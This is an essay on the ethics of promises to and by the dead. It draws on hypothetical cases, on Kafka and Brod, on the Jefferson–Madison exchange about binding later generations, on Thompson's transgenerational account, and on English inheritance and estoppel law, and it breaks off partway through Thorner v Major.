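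Perhaps someone else could release Zaina on Yvonne's behalf. If Zaina had owed Yvonne money, Yvonne's heirs could forgive the debt. Yvonne could also have appointed someone, for example by telling Zaina to ask her sister for a release if the promises ever became too hard to keep. Otherwise it is hard to see how the sister would get this power, since she never had any say in whom Zaina married. On Albrecht's account, a parent can accept a promise for a child, which suggests that a proxy might also give a release. But Zaina is Yvonne's most natural proxy, and a promise hardly binds someone who can release herself from it.

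The sister would be more useful as a witness to what Yvonne would have said. Church (2010), answering a question on the website AskPhilosophers, suggests asking whether the dead person would have wanted the promise kept even after their death. On this answer, a promise may be set aside whenever the promisee would have released the promisor. This is the most attractive of the four answers because it depends on Yvonne's own views and allows different results for her three requests.

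Still, a hypothetical release doesn't have the same authority as an actual one. Even if you are sure that a friend would lend you her bicycle, you should normally ask before you take it. Zaina can't ask Yvonne, so the best substitute she has is a careful guess about what Yvonne would say.

### Evidence for a hypothetical release

Sidgwick expects general agreement that a promisee *ought* to release the promisor when a promise's effects turn out very differently from what anyone foresaw, but he finds it hard to say how far the promisor is bound if the promisee refuses. Whether Yvonne *would* have released Zaina is a separate question, and depends on what Yvonne was like. She may have been jealous or stubborn. People often remember the dead as kinder than they were, so it is easy to assume that Yvonne would have done what a generous person would do.

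"She would have wanted me to be happy" is therefore weak evidence. Yvonne presumably already wanted Zaina to be happy when she asked her not to remarry. Better evidence would be specific to this promise, such as what Yvonne said about her reasons, whether she had released Zaina from similar promises before, and whether she had foreseen the present situation. She clearly had foreseen it, because she expected that Zaina might love someone else and accepted this, but still asked her not to marry. She might have softened if she had seen Zaina with her new partner, but we could imagine almost anyone changing their mind in a similar way.

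Zaina is also badly placed to judge. She may be the only witness to what Yvonne said, she would benefit from being released, and Yvonne can't contradict her. She could ask somebody who knew Yvonne well and has no stake in the wedding, preferably before saying which answer she hopes for. She could also consider whether a half-remembered remark would persuade her that Yvonne wanted her to give up tea as well. If it wouldn't, she shouldn't rely on a similar remark to drink coffee.

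### Conditions that nobody stated

Some promises end without a release. Riedener and Schwind describe Leo, who promises his model of HMS *Beagle* to Karen because she shares his passion for model ships. Karen then loses interest, sells her collection and says she still wants the *Beagle* as kindling. Leo doesn't have to give it to her, although she hasn't released him. Similarly, if a violinist has promised a neighbour not to play on Sundays, the duty weakens as the neighbour goes deaf. A promise depends on the reason the promisor communicated in making it, and the duty ends when that reason disappears.

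Sidgwick mentions a broader view, that every promise binds only while the material circumstances remain the same. Taken literally, this would cancel most promises worth having, because people ask for promises partly in case circumstances change. Zaina's new relationship is a change of circumstances, but it is exactly the change Yvonne had in mind.

The coffee promise is more likely to have ended this way. Its point was presumably to protect Zaina's health, and she now has no reason to think it does. But she may not be entitled to rely on her own opinion. Riedener and Schwind imagine that Rose, a devout Christian, promises Sam she will help baptize his daughter, and then loses her faith. She still owes him her help if he could know everything that changed her mind and still reasonably believe that baptism would do his daughter good.

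Yvonne's belief about caffeine is harder to defend than Sam's about baptism. Riedener and Schwind set a low standard for reasonable belief, but it excludes plain blunders, and Yvonne had no real evidence. If the promise was only about Zaina's health, it has probably lapsed. Zaina complains that the matter is trivial, but that is a worse reason for breaking the promise, since a trivial promise is usually easy to keep.

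Zaina may have already done everything she promised about the money, because Yvonne asked her to set up a trust and she did. She may still have a duty not to undermine it, but she doesn't have to defend the research or give it any more of her time. Whether the law would let anyone change the trust's purpose is a separate question.

### If Zaina had only listened

Suppose that Yvonne made the same three requests, and Zaina held her hand and said nothing. Or suppose Zaina said that she had no plans to marry again, and meant it. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius held in *On Promises* that someone who sincerely states an intention may later change it, and can be blamed only for the circumstances of the change. In both cases Zaina has promised nothing, so there is only Yvonne's wish to consider.

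The wish about the money loses very little force without a promise. The money was Yvonne's, and people generally have a strong claim to decide what happens to their own property, so if Zaina was to handle it, she would have good reason to follow Yvonne's instructions anyway. But the wishes about coffee and marriage concern Zaina's life, over which Yvonne had no such authority. Zaina might give up coffee for a while out of love or as a way of grieving. If she later remarried, she would be going against a wish that Yvonne had no right to impose on her.

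A promise therefore adds most where the wish alone had least authority. By promising, Zaina gave Yvonne a say in something that had been entirely Zaina's to decide. She also changed which reasons she may act on. Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, gives the example of a promise to go on holiday with a friend. A conscientious promisor leaves the attractions of a later invitation out of the decision, rather than weighing them against the promise. If Zaina had only listened to Yvonne's wish, the pleasure of a good espresso would be reason enough to order one, but because she promised, she needs a better reason.

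Silence can still mislead. If Yvonne took Zaina's silence for agreement, and would otherwise have asked her sister to set up the trust, Zaina should have spoken up. It would have been a cruel conversation at a deathbed, but it would have left Yvonne time to make other arrangements.

### What Brod told Kafka

When Franz Kafka died in 1924, his friend Max Brod found two undated notes addressed to him that Kafka had never sent. Cohen (2015), in *The Betrayed(?) Wills of Kafka and Brod*, prints both. In one, written in ink, Kafka asked Brod to burn every diary, manuscript, letter and sketch unread, including any that other people had. In the other, written in pencil and probably older, he let a few published works remain but asked Brod to burn everything else. Brod published the papers instead, including *The Trial* and *The Castle*.

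Brod never promised to burn Kafka's papers, though people often describe this as a broken promise. In 1921 Kafka showed him a folded note and told him that his will would be quite simple, a request that Brod burn everything. Brod answered that if Kafka seriously expected this of him, he would not do it. They were joking, as usual, but Brod maintained that each knew the other was serious. Brod had therefore refused Kafka's wish in advance. Kafka had three years to find someone else, but he left the note in his desk.

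Brod had refused Kafka's request, so he had no promise to be released from, but Kafka's wish still counted for something, especially since it concerned his own papers. Cohen separates two kinds of reason that Brod gave for disregarding it. One was the manuscripts' value to the public. The other was that Kafka's true wish was different, since he had left the job to a man who had already refused it, and had later let a newspaper reprint pieces from a book that he had said in the pencil note nobody should reprint. Brod also thought that Kafka wrote both notes during an unusually self-critical period and had become happier in his last year.

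But there is also good evidence that Kafka meant what he wrote. Brod found the covers of ten large notebooks whose contents Kafka had destroyed. According to Literary Hub's *Kafka's Last Wish, Brod's First Betrayal*, Dora Diamant, who was with Kafka in his last months, burned some of his papers in front of him because he wanted her to. Kafka's father signed a contract allowing Brod to publish, but this is no evidence of what Kafka wanted.

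Brod admitted that none of this had decided the matter. He wrote that the value of the work would have been enough even if he had seen no objection to the validity of Kafka's wishes. His admission suggests a useful test for claims about what a dead person really wanted. If the claimant would have done the same thing whatever the evidence showed, the claim isn't what justifies the act. Brod was not a neutral judge either. As The Nation recounts, he went on to write the first biography of Kafka, three critical studies, various memoirs and a stage version of *The Castle*.

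The public-value argument seems strong enough to justify publishing the novels, given that Brod had promised nothing. It is weaker for private letters, some of which other people had written. Brod could have burned the letters and still published *The Trial*. Authors' families have also overridden their wishes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Franz Kafka* reports that Vladimir Nabokov wanted his last novel destroyed if he died before finishing it, and that his son published its 138 notecards in 2009. Ernest Hemingway's widow published about 600 of the letters he had wanted to keep out of print. The value of *The Trial* doesn't justify either decision, so each needs its own defence.

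If Brod had promised to burn the papers, he would have wronged Kafka by saving them, though he might still have been right to save the novels. Kafka could have given the papers to Diamant, who was willing to burn them, and a false promise from Brod would have taken away his reason to do so. Brod never agreed to burn them, but Literary Hub still describes him as having a guilty conscience. In 1928 he published a novel whose narrator refuses to destroy a dead friend's papers because they are too valuable. Brod's guilt doesn't prove that he owed Kafka anything, but it does suggest that he felt the pull of Kafka's wish.

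### Weighing the promise against living people's needs

Zaina thinks it may be more important to consider the living than to respect the wishes of the dead. The person who wrote to Church had a related difficulty. When keeping a promise would badly hurt someone, we can normally compare that harm with the harm of disappointing the promisee, but it isn't clear what to compare it with if the promisee is dead. People who believe the dead can be harmed can still compare the two harms, while others can compare the duties by asking how solemnly Zaina gave her word and how much Yvonne entrusted to her.

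If a dead person's wishes matter at all, they must sometimes outweigh a minor inconvenience to a living person. In *Posthumous Repugnancy*, Kultgen considers the opposing idea that no amount of posthumous harm can outweigh even the smallest harm to the living. An executor could then ignore a will just to avoid signing some papers, which hardly anyone who thinks the dead have claims would accept.

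Which of Zaina's needs count depends partly on what she promised to disregard. In Owens's holiday example, the promise excludes the appeal of another invitation from consideration, but not a moderately serious injury. If the injury alone justifies staying at home, the promise no longer binds and the friend isn't wronged. But suppose the injury justifies staying away only when combined with the appeal of the other invitation. Owens thinks staying away may then be justified all things considered, but still wrongs the friend.

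Zaina's promise was meant to exclude her own wish to marry as a reason for marrying. Her current partner's interests are different, because the partner promised Yvonne nothing and may need the security that marriage gives. The size of the sacrifice also matters. Sidgwick thought people stop agreeing that a promise binds once keeping it would demand a disproportionate sacrifice from the promisor. Zaina is in her sixties, and giving up marriage for the rest of her life to preserve a distinction Yvonne can no longer enjoy would be a very large sacrifice. She is probably free to marry, but she should not tell herself that Yvonne would have agreed, because the evidence suggests otherwise.

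### After a justified breach

H. L. A. Hart, whom Owens quotes, saw no contradiction in having an obligation to someone and recognizing that one ought not to fulfil it. If that is Zaina's position, she can be right to marry and still be accountable for not meeting her obligation to Yvonne. But nobody can forgive her on Yvonne's behalf, so any guilt she feels may have no natural end.

It is also doubtful that the dead can be compensated. Heathwood quotes a recent paper that takes it as obvious that a victim who has been killed cannot be. But Heathwood also points out that if we can benefit the dead, we may have reason to compensate them for mistreatment they suffered while alive. On that view, Zaina might make some amends by finishing a project that Yvonne had cared about.

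She may also have a duty to do the next best thing, whether or not she owes compensation. Riedener and Schwind give the example of Nathan, who promises his children to give up tobacco and then smokes a few cigarettes at a party. He must stop again, not just apologize, because the promise was about his health, which still gives him a reason not to smoke. The same reasoning applies when the promised act was never permissible. If Uma promises to help Theo get a job by killing a rival applicant, she must not kill anyone, but she may well owe Theo some help with his application.

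Yvonne wanted to keep something that belonged only to her and Zaina. If Zaina marries, she can still keep the old ring, decline to repeat the vows she made to Yvonne, and tell her new partner why. If it ever became possible and right to redirect the trust, she should probably choose research into the illness that killed Yvonne over whichever cause does the most good, because that research would be much closer to what Yvonne was trying to achieve.

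### Time and the growing number of the dead

Kultgen's argument makes it hard to defend the view, which some people will hold, that a promise weakens just because ten years have passed. In *Posthumous Repugnancy*, Rosa dies contented at a hundred with one weak desire unfulfilled, that people will only ever speak well of her. Her neighbours decide that she was the Antichrist and found a cult that speaks ill of her every day for thousands of years. In this example, small posthumous harms add up until they outweigh a very good life, which Kultgen thinks nobody on their deathbed could reasonably fear.

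Defenders of posthumous harm might reply that the later insults harm Rosa less, or that the total harm has a limit. Kultgen answers that nothing about her desire changes after she dies, so one of two identical insults would have to be less harmful merely because it came later. Coming later does not seem to reduce the harm to living victims either. Suppose an enemy follows a travelling salesperson for thirty years, secretly spreading lies in each new town. Few people who think the first lie did harm would say the fiftieth did less just because it came later.

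Yvonne's wishes have not changed since her death either, so anyone who thinks Zaina's promise has weakened should be able to say what has changed apart from the date. Over time, the point of a promise may disappear, as it probably has with the coffee, and the burden of keeping it may grow. Memories also fade, so it becomes harder to say what Yvonne would have thought about situations she never considered. But that is a reason to be less confident about releasing Zaina as well as about binding her.

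Rosa's case concerns many small harms to one person, whereas Ott worried about the number of the dead. Suppose a town has 10,000 residents and 100 people die each year, each leaving a wish that will take the living ten hours a year for ever. After a century the residents owe the dead 100,000 hours a year, or ten hours each. After a thousand years they owe 100 hours each, and the figure keeps rising. If every wish expired after fifty years, the burden would never exceed five hours each a year.

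The example supports some limit on the claims of the dead, though not necessarily an expiry date. The town could instead restrict what any one person may ask, or give very little weight to wishes that would take up other people's time, if no living person has agreed to carry them out. Promises are less of a threat, because people can promise only so much of their own lives. Zaina's promises about coffee and marriage can't take up anyone's time after she dies, but the trust will still need trustees to spend Yvonne's money on caffeine research, and they may never have met either woman.

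## Does a promise bind anyone after the person who made it has died?

Yvonne's trust will one day have trustees who never promised her anything. Mara's daughter, who has inherited her mother's money, is in a similar position. While clearing her mother's house, she finds Tom's manuscript in a cupboard, with a note in Mara's handwriting about her promise to him.

The obvious thing for the daughter to say is that the promise was Mara's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Aquinas thought of a promise as an act by which the person making it binds himself. If Mara had told Tom in the hospital that her daughter would publish the book, the daughter could have answered that nobody had asked her. It would be odd if dying gave Mara a power over her daughter that she never had while she was alive. The objection to inherited promises is therefore simple:

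1. A promise gives a duty to perform only to someone who chose to undertake it.
2. Mara's daughter never chose to undertake this one.
3. So Mara's promise gives her no duty to publish the book.

This seems right but incomplete. A promise can also change what people leave behind, and a successor may acquire duties by taking it over. The daughter might owe something because of what she inherited, because she took over her mother's post, because she belongs to a body that made the promise, or because she has agreed to it herself.

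### A charge on what she inherits

Suppose Mara had borrowed £5,000 from Tom's sister and died before repaying it. Most people would think the sister should be repaid before Mara's daughter inherits anything, even though the daughter didn't borrow the money. The usual explanation is that Mara could leave only what remained after her debts, so the £5,000 was never part of her daughter's inheritance.

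Locke, in *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), used similar reasoning about allegiance to governments. A man must keep his own promises, but he "cannot, by any compact whatsoever, bind his children or posterity", because his son will grow up to be as free as he was. But he can attach conditions to his land, which the son must accept only if he wants the land. If someone's only tie to a government is that he holds land under it, Locke says, his obligation "begins and ends with the enjoyment", so he may sell the land and go elsewhere.

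This also explains why the duty is limited to the amount inherited. Suppose it would cost £5,000 to print Tom's book and Mara left her daughter £3,000. Once the daughter has spent the £3,000, anything more would come from money that was never Mara's to commit. Without this limit, a parent could ruin a child by making extravagant promises, and the child could do nothing about it. The daughter owes nothing on this ground if Mara left her nothing or if she turns down the inheritance.

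It is also unclear whether Mara's promise created a charge, since she mainly promised her own work rather than money. If Tom had given her £5,000 for the printing, she would have held it for that purpose, and so would her daughter. Otherwise, Mara may have been free to leave her savings as she liked. Courts have their own rules about which claims an estate must meet. The manuscript is a clearer case. Tom gave it to Mara to publish, and her daughter inherited it with that purpose attached. The daughter probably doesn't have to publish it, but she has good reason not to burn it, and to hand it over if somebody else offers to publish it.

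### Taking over an office

Now suppose Mara ran a small press and promised Tom, as its director, that the press would publish his book. After her death the press appoints Colin, who has never heard of Tom. Colin can't refuse to pay the paper supplier just because Mara placed the order, and he seems equally bound to publish Tom's book. He freely became director, knowing that directors have to deal with what earlier directors agreed. This largely answers the objection about voluntariness, even if he didn't choose each of his duties.

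Colin is bound only by promises Mara made as director and within a director's powers. If she told Tom over a drink that she would check his punctuation herself, Colin doesn't have to do it. If the press has always allowed its directors to drop books that will lose money, the promise to Tom was subject to that condition from the beginning. Colin can also resign, in which case the obligation passes to the next director.

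Mara's daughter holds no such office. Some families do treat being the eldest child as something like an office with duties, but eldest children don't choose the role, and one who never accepted it can raise the original objection again.

Officials also matter because they apply dead people's decisions to the living. Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025) argue that one generation can subject another to its will even if their lives never overlap. They think this happens when the earlier generation tried to guide the later one, and the later generation's officials treat the inherited rules as reasons to act and can enforce them. This persuasively describes how an old commitment can stay in force for centuries, but it doesn't establish that the officials are right to treat the commitment as a reason to act, and Colin could reasonably ask why he should treat it as one.

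### Bodies that outlive their members

One answer for Colin is that the promisor still exists, because the press itself made the promise. People say the same of towns, churches, companies and, above all, states. Meyer holds that a state, as a legal person that lasts for generations, can have obligations arising from what earlier members did in its name. Leshem (2018), in *The state as a moral person and the problem of transgenerational binding*, observes that modern states assume, usually without saying so, that one generation has the power to bind later ones by laws and contracts. Leshem's two cases are constitutions and government debt.

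But a state pays its debts with its citizens' taxes, and the citizens may not have been born when it borrowed the money. Butt (2006), in *Nations, Overlapping Generations and Historic Injustice*, tries to explain how they could still share the responsibility. In his example, the rulers of Nation A took a treasure from Nation B two hundred years ago and hid it. This year someone in A finds it, and A's government refuses to give it back. Although nobody alive today took the treasure, keeping it is a new wrong. A year later, perhaps 5 per cent of A's adults have joined the electorate since the refusal. The other 95 per cent were already in it, so A is still the nation that refused. If the newcomers now vote against compensating B, they join in a new refusal. If this happens every year for fifty years, A will have wronged B 51 times, and all its citizens will have acted wrongly even if none of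 them was alive for the first vote.

Butt's argument is about injustice, but it also applies fairly well to a state that defaults on a loan and keeps refusing to pay. It is less useful for a promise that falls due in two hundred years, because nobody refuses anything until then, so no new wrongs connect one generation with the next. The state would have to be bound simply because it was still the same state. Butt calls an organization that keeps its identity while its members change a "conglomerate collectivity", a term borrowed from the philosopher Peter French.

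Butt imagines a plague that kills everyone in Nation A over the age of 18, leaving the country to people who have come of age since the government's refusal. Butt thinks the nation would then no longer be responsible for what it did before. This is awkward, because ordinary births and deaths will also replace every citizen eventually. Butt can reply that with ordinary turnover, each group of newcomers joins a body that is already liable and has its own chance to put things right. One could instead argue that a state is the same agent as long as its institutions continue. On that view, the young survivors who take over the treasury and the signed agreements also take over the debts. The choice between these views matters a good deal for long-lived promises. The second seems closer to how people already think of companies, which still owe their debts even if all their staff and shareholders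 are replaced at once.

Neither view supports holding Mara's daughter to Mara's promise. A group can make a promise only if it has some way of deciding and someone who can speak for it. Mara's family had no way of deciding as a group, and Mara never claimed to be promising on the family's behalf.

### Agreeing to it oneself

If the daughter reads the manuscript, loves it, and calls Tom's sister to promise that she will publish it, that new promise gives her a duty. It has a new promisor and a new promisee, who set its terms and could agree on a shorter book or a later date. Tom's sister can also release the daughter, whereas Tom could no longer release Mara. Before the call, the daughter was free to leave the manuscript alone. Her endorsement of Mara's promise therefore can't show that she had inherited a duty, and it can't be the reason she ought to endorse the promise in the first place.

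Few successors explicitly endorse a dead person's promise, so people who rely on endorsement usually have to infer it from silence. Locke thought that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its roads tacitly consents to its laws for as long as they do so. He thought people overlook this consent because each person gives it separately on coming of age, rather than all together.

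Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), replied that people can consent tacitly only when they believe the matter depends on their choice. Most people believe they were born owing allegiance to their government, so he thought it absurd to infer that they chose it. A poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives from one day's wages to the next can't simply leave, either. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who doesn't freely accept the captain's authority by staying on board when the alternative is to drown. Hume's best example of real tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws.

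Colin would pass Hume's test if he read the contracts before taking the job, but Mara's daughter would not pass it merely by leaving the manuscript in the cupboard while she decides what to do.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

Hume also denied that an ancient agreement could give a modern government its authority. He argued that this would require the consent of fathers to bind even their most remote descendants, which republican writers would never allow. But he still thought that stability requires the young to follow roughly the path their parents marked out. If one generation left all at once and another replaced it, as with silkworms or butterflies, the new generation might choose its own government without regard to its predecessor's. Human generations overlap, because somebody dies and somebody is born every hour, so there is never a moment at which a whole new generation could choose.

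In a letter to James Madison dated 6 September 1789 (*Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, University of Chicago Press), Thomas Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another. He started from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it produces without owning it outright. He argued that if a man could load his land with any amount of debt, he could consume the income of several generations to come, and the land would then belong to the dead. Jefferson thought that what was true of each man was true of all of them together.

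To work out how long a nation's debts could last, Jefferson first imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die on the same day 34 years later. At 21 they may borrow for 34 years, at 22 for 33 years, and at 54 for only one. Members of a real generation die on different days, so he concluded that a nation's commitment expires when more than half of those who were adults when it was made are dead.

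Jefferson calculated how long a nation's debts could bind it from a table by the French naturalist Buffon, which gave the ages at which 23,994 people had died. A society with that many births every year, whose members lived to the ages in the table, would have a constant population of 617,703, including 348,417 people over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. Jefferson rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that no nation could validly extend a debt beyond that term, and that constitutions and laws would lapse then too.

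In a population of constant size, this is also when people who were adults at the time of the vote stop being a majority of living adults, so the date isn't arbitrary. But the rule doesn't answer the objection about voluntariness. Because Jefferson protects newcomers only as a group, and only once they are a majority, someone who turns 21 the day after the vote must help pay the debt for almost 19 years without having had a say in it.

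In Jefferson's best example, Louis XV and his contemporaries borrow money from Genoa and spend it all on food and drink. They pay no interest for 19 years, after which France must pay 12⅝ per cent of the loan every year for ever. (This is roughly what a lender charging 5 per cent would want, since the debt would grow to about 2.53 times the original loan in 19 years, and 5 per cent of that is 12.6 per cent of the loan.) Jefferson says that the borrowers' descendants need not work to pay the Genoese, and it is hard to disagree.

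Jefferson also anticipated two replies. The first was that heirs do pay their ancestors' debts. He called this rule "municipal only, not moral", meaning that a society chooses to pass on a dead man's land on condition that whoever takes it pays his creditors. No authority stands above two successive generations to impose such a condition, so they are related as one independent nation is to another. The second reply was that the living can always repeal an old law, so they accept it if they leave it alone. Jefferson answered that the power of repeal isn't enough, because representation is unequal, factions capture the assemblies and bribery corrupts them. His answer also counts against treating a successor's silence as endorsement.

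### What the dead paid for

Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (4 February 1790), replied that nature gave the living only the earth in its natural state. The dead cleared and built on it, and he thought their improvements "form a charge against the living who take the benefit of them". He added that some debts pay for things that later generations need as much as the borrowers do, such as repelling an invasion whose effects would have lasted for centuries. He suggested that the United States had incurred its existing debt mainly for posterity and might need more than 19 years to pay it off.

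Madison's condition was that the living must not owe more than the dead advanced to them. The same limit applied to the daughter's inheritance, but here it covers a whole nation. If an earlier generation borrowed 12 million to build a harbour worth 10 million to its successors, the successors would owe no more than 10 million. They would owe nothing on the Genoese loan, since nothing remains of the food and drink. Madison doubted that many of the burdens nations inherit would meet his condition, so he and Jefferson were closer in practice than their principles suggest.

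The argument has two weak points. First, unlike Mara's daughter, who can refuse her inheritance, people can't refuse the benefit of growing up in a country that was never conquered. A stranger who paints your house while you are on holiday can't bill you for it, even if the house looks better, and the living might say the same to ancestors who made improvements without asking. That reply is perhaps weaker for things they choose to keep using, like the harbour. Second, Madison thought the living could meet the charge only by carrying out the will of the dead that accompanied the improvements. Someone who uses an old library may well owe something towards its upkeep, but it's much less clear that he must also enforce the founder's rule about who may read there.

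*Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* sets Madison's remark beside a passage from Thomas Paine's *Agrarian Justice*, in which Paine argued that only the value of an improvement, not the earth itself, can be private property. Paine concluded that landowners owe the community a ground-rent. Madison used the same distinction between the earth and its improvements to argue that the living owe something to the dead.

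Madison also defended tacit assent, which Hume had attacked. Jefferson's rule relies on majority rule, which isn't a law of nature. If people are bound only by what they expressly accept, each newcomer would also have to expressly accept that a majority may decide. Madison saw no way to avoid this except by presuming that people agree to established laws unless they dissent. This reply is effective against Jefferson, but it doesn't answer Hume's example of the man on the ship, because it shows that government would be very inconvenient without tacit assent, not that anybody has given it.

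### Burke and Paine

While Jefferson and Madison were writing privately, the same dispute became public in Britain. Edmund Burke, in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), pointed out that the Parliament of 1689 had submitted itself, its heirs and its posterity to the Crown for ever. He described society as a partnership of the living, the dead and those not yet born. Thomas Paine replied in *Rights of Man* (1791) that the Parliament of 1689 could bind itself and the people it represented, but had no right to bind anyone who came later. He called governing from beyond the grave a ridiculous kind of tyranny. He argued that old laws stay in force because the living consent to them by not repealing them, a view Jefferson had rejected.

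Under international law, a treaty can remain in force indefinitely. Fleming (2024), in *Agreements 'Beyond the Grave'*, finds an argument against this in Jefferson and Paine. According to this "Authority Argument", treaties need time limits because political authority lasts only for a limited time.

Burke's idea of society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn describes well how countries see themselves. It is incomplete as a justification, because some partners set the terms and died before the others were born. Paine seems right that no parliament could commit the unborn to obey a royal family forever. But his argument is about ruling people, and it has less force against a promise to pay for something that the unborn would later use. Locke had drawn this distinction a century earlier, when he argued that a father could not bind his son but could attach conditions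 to the land he left him.

### Thompson's account

The Australian philosopher Janna Thompson tries to justify something like Burke's partnership by starting from what living individuals want. The University of Notre Dame's teaching site, God and the Good Life, prints long extracts from her work in *Janna Thompson's "Identity and Obligation in a Transgenerational Polity"*. People have what Thompson calls lifetime-transcending interests, which concern things that happened before their lives or may happen after them. They care about how their grandchildren will live and what will become of their ideals, and she argues that a meaningful life is hard to imagine without some concern of this kind. These interests lead people to make demands on those who will survive them.

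In her example, Aunt Mabel, a fundamentalist Christian, wants a church burial with all her organs intact. Her only surviving relative is an atheist who thinks that bodies should be cremated after doctors have taken whatever could save a life. But the atheist also has firm wishes about her own body and thinks that her survivors ought to respect them. So she has reason to support a practice of following the wishes of the dead, including Aunt Mabel's.

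The argument about promises has the same form:

1. We make commitments that will outlast us, and we think our successors ought to honour them.
2. We can be entitled to expect this only under a practice in which each generation honours the legitimate commitments of the one before.
3. That practice applies to us as well.
4. So we ought to honour the legitimate commitments of our predecessors.

A government that takes out fifty-year loans while repudiating treaties signed two generations ago claims a power to bind its successors that it denies its predecessors had. Unlike the hope that others will follow our example, this argument holds even if our successors never find out what we did. It also partly answers the objection that promises bind only those who chose to make them, because although the living never made the old promise, they did choose to make lasting promises of their own.

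If Mara's daughter has written a will, she expects something of her own survivors and should accept similar demands from the dead. But Thompson distinguishes between asking survivors not to wreck what a person cared about and asking them to carry on that person's projects, and her case for a duty not to slander the dead relies only on the first. Publishing someone else's book means carrying on their project, so on this reasoning the daughter needn't publish the manuscript, but she shouldn't destroy it or tell people it was worthless if she hasn't read it.

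Thompson can explain fairly easily why unjust promises don't bind successors. Suppose a government once promised a neighbouring state that it would always send back escaped slaves. The neighbour never had a legitimate claim to this, even while the people who promised it were alive, so their successors inherit no obligation.

A reckless promise is harder to deal with. Imagine a town council that promises a company free water for two hundred years in return for a fountain. The promise is a very bad bargain, though not a wicked one, and the people paying for the water a century later had no chance to object. Thompson's approach suggests asking whether they would think themselves entitled to impose such a burden on their own successors. If they wouldn't, they can refuse it without inconsistency. But people may judge their ancestors' bargains more strictly than their own. For example, a town might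 object to the fountain agreement just after issuing hundred-year bonds to pay for a summer festival. The townspeople ought therefore to apply the test to their own borrowing first.

Suppose a generation asks nothing of its successors. It pays all its debts within its own lifetime, signs only short agreements and leaves no instructions about its property or its graves. Step 1 is then false of that generation, and it can drop the old treaties without contradicting itself. Thompson could answer that such people are rarer than they appear, because even a millionaire who locks great paintings away for his own pleasure depends on other people continuing to value art, or his pleasure would make no sense. But relying on what other people value is different from demanding that they keep one's promises, and someone can hope that later generations will behave well without claiming any right to it.

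Thompson's better reply is that practices for making and keeping lasting commitments are good for everyone in a community, including people not yet born who will want to use them. The undemanding generation would then have a duty to maintain such practices for its grandchildren, whatever it wanted for itself. But this argument no longer depends on consistency, and it gives weaker support to each particular promise, since a practice can survive the loss of a few old treaties. The problem may not arise very often, because a generation that really asked nothing would also have to stop insisting that the neighbouring country keep its side of the treaty.

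### Less than full performance

A successor can have a duty that falls between doing everything the promisor would have had to do and doing nothing. Mara's promise ruled out weighing a free summer against Tom's book, in the way that Owens describes, but her daughter promised nothing and may count her own free summer as a reason against publishing. She might still have a duty to give the promise some weight. She would then have to read the manuscript and find out the cost of printing it before deciding, and she could not refuse merely because publishing it would be a nuisance. She could do this conscientiously and still decide not to publish.

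A duty to compensate is different again, because it depends on what other people did because they relied on the promise. Suppose a designer spent three weeks on a cover because Mara told her the book was going ahead. The designer has a claim to be paid even if the book never appears and no one still owes Tom anything, as long as Mara left enough money to pay her.

The town could treat the water company in the same way. Say the company spent £4 million on pipes because of the council's promise, has recovered £3 million so far, and expects the free water to be worth another £20 million. If the town had to pay the full remaining value of the promise, ending it early would cost £20 million. If it only had to cover what the company lost by relying on the promise, it would owe £1 million. Paying the smaller amount is easier to defend to people who never agreed to the bargain, and it still gives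 companies some reason to trust a council's word.

Jefferson would not have conceded even that much. He thought people who had bought hereditary offices and privileges from earlier governments were like honest buyers of something the seller had no right to sell, and that reimbursing them was a matter of generosity. He wanted France to announce the 19-year limit in its new constitution so that future lenders would know about it before they lent. The limit would be fair to them, but much harder on someone who had paid in good faith a generation earlier, particularly if the public still uses what the money bought.

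## How does the law treat the promises and wishes of the dead?

The designer who drew a cover for Tom's book could still claim her fee after Mara's death. In England and Wales, most claims against a person survive as claims against their estate, which is everything they owned when they died. The executors named in the will, or administrators if there is no will, must pay the debts before anyone inherits.

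Suppose Mara left £6,000, her funeral cost £3,000, and she owed the designer £1,800 and a bank £7,200. The funeral is paid for first, which leaves £3,000 for debts of £9,000. Each creditor therefore gets a third of what they are owed, which is £600 for the designer and £2,400 for the bank. Mara's daughter inherits nothing, but she doesn't have to pay the remaining £6,000. American law is similar, though many states reject claims that creditors don't make within a few months.

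This doesn't show that Mara, now dead, still owes anybody anything, because judges and legislators may enforce a dead person's commitments for the sake of the living. If debts vanished at death, few banks would lend to anyone over eighty. Legal rules are good evidence of which commitments people have found worth enforcing and what practical problems they met, but someone who thinks the dead can't be wronged could support nearly all of these rules.

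Most contracts bind the estate too. If Mara had contracted to sell her flat and then died, her executors would have to complete the sale. Contracts that depend on one person's skill or character usually end when that person dies. In *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), a case about a music hall that burned down, Mr Justice Blackburn gave the example of an author who agrees to write a book but dies before finishing it. The author's executors don't have to finish it. A publisher who paid in advance may be able to recover the money, but can't insist on a substitute author.

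### Thorner v Major

A person who has promised to leave someone a farm can normally still change their will, because a will has no effect until death. In *Thorner v Major* (2009), the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, had to decide what should happen when the person who made the promise had died without a will.

Peter Thorner owned Steart Farm in Somerset and had no wife or children. David Thorner, his cousin's son, began working there in 1976 and did substantial work without pay for nearly thirty years. During the 1980s David came to hope that he would inherit the farm. Peter never told him so outright, but in 1990, according to the New Law Journal's *Estoppel—Proprietary estoppel—Conduct leading representee to act to his detriment* (2009), he handed David a bonus notice for two life insurance policies worth about £20,000 and said "that's for my death duties".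 Peter made other indirect remarks in later years, and David stayed instead of pursuing other opportunities.

In 1997 Peter made a will that left David most of his estate, including the farm. He later destroyed it to cut out a different beneficiary, and he never made another. When he died in 2005, the farm was due to go to his closest blood relatives under the intestacy rules, which apply when there is no valid will.

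David relied on proprietary estoppel. As the UK Supreme Court's *Guest and another (Appellant) v Guest (Respondent)* (2022) explains, this doctrine applies when one person assures another that they have or will get an interest in some property, and the other reasonably relies on this to their detriment. The trial judge found that Peter had given such an assurance and awarded David the farm. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision because it thought an assurance had to be clear and unequivocal, and it saw no finding that Peter had meant David to rely on his remarks.

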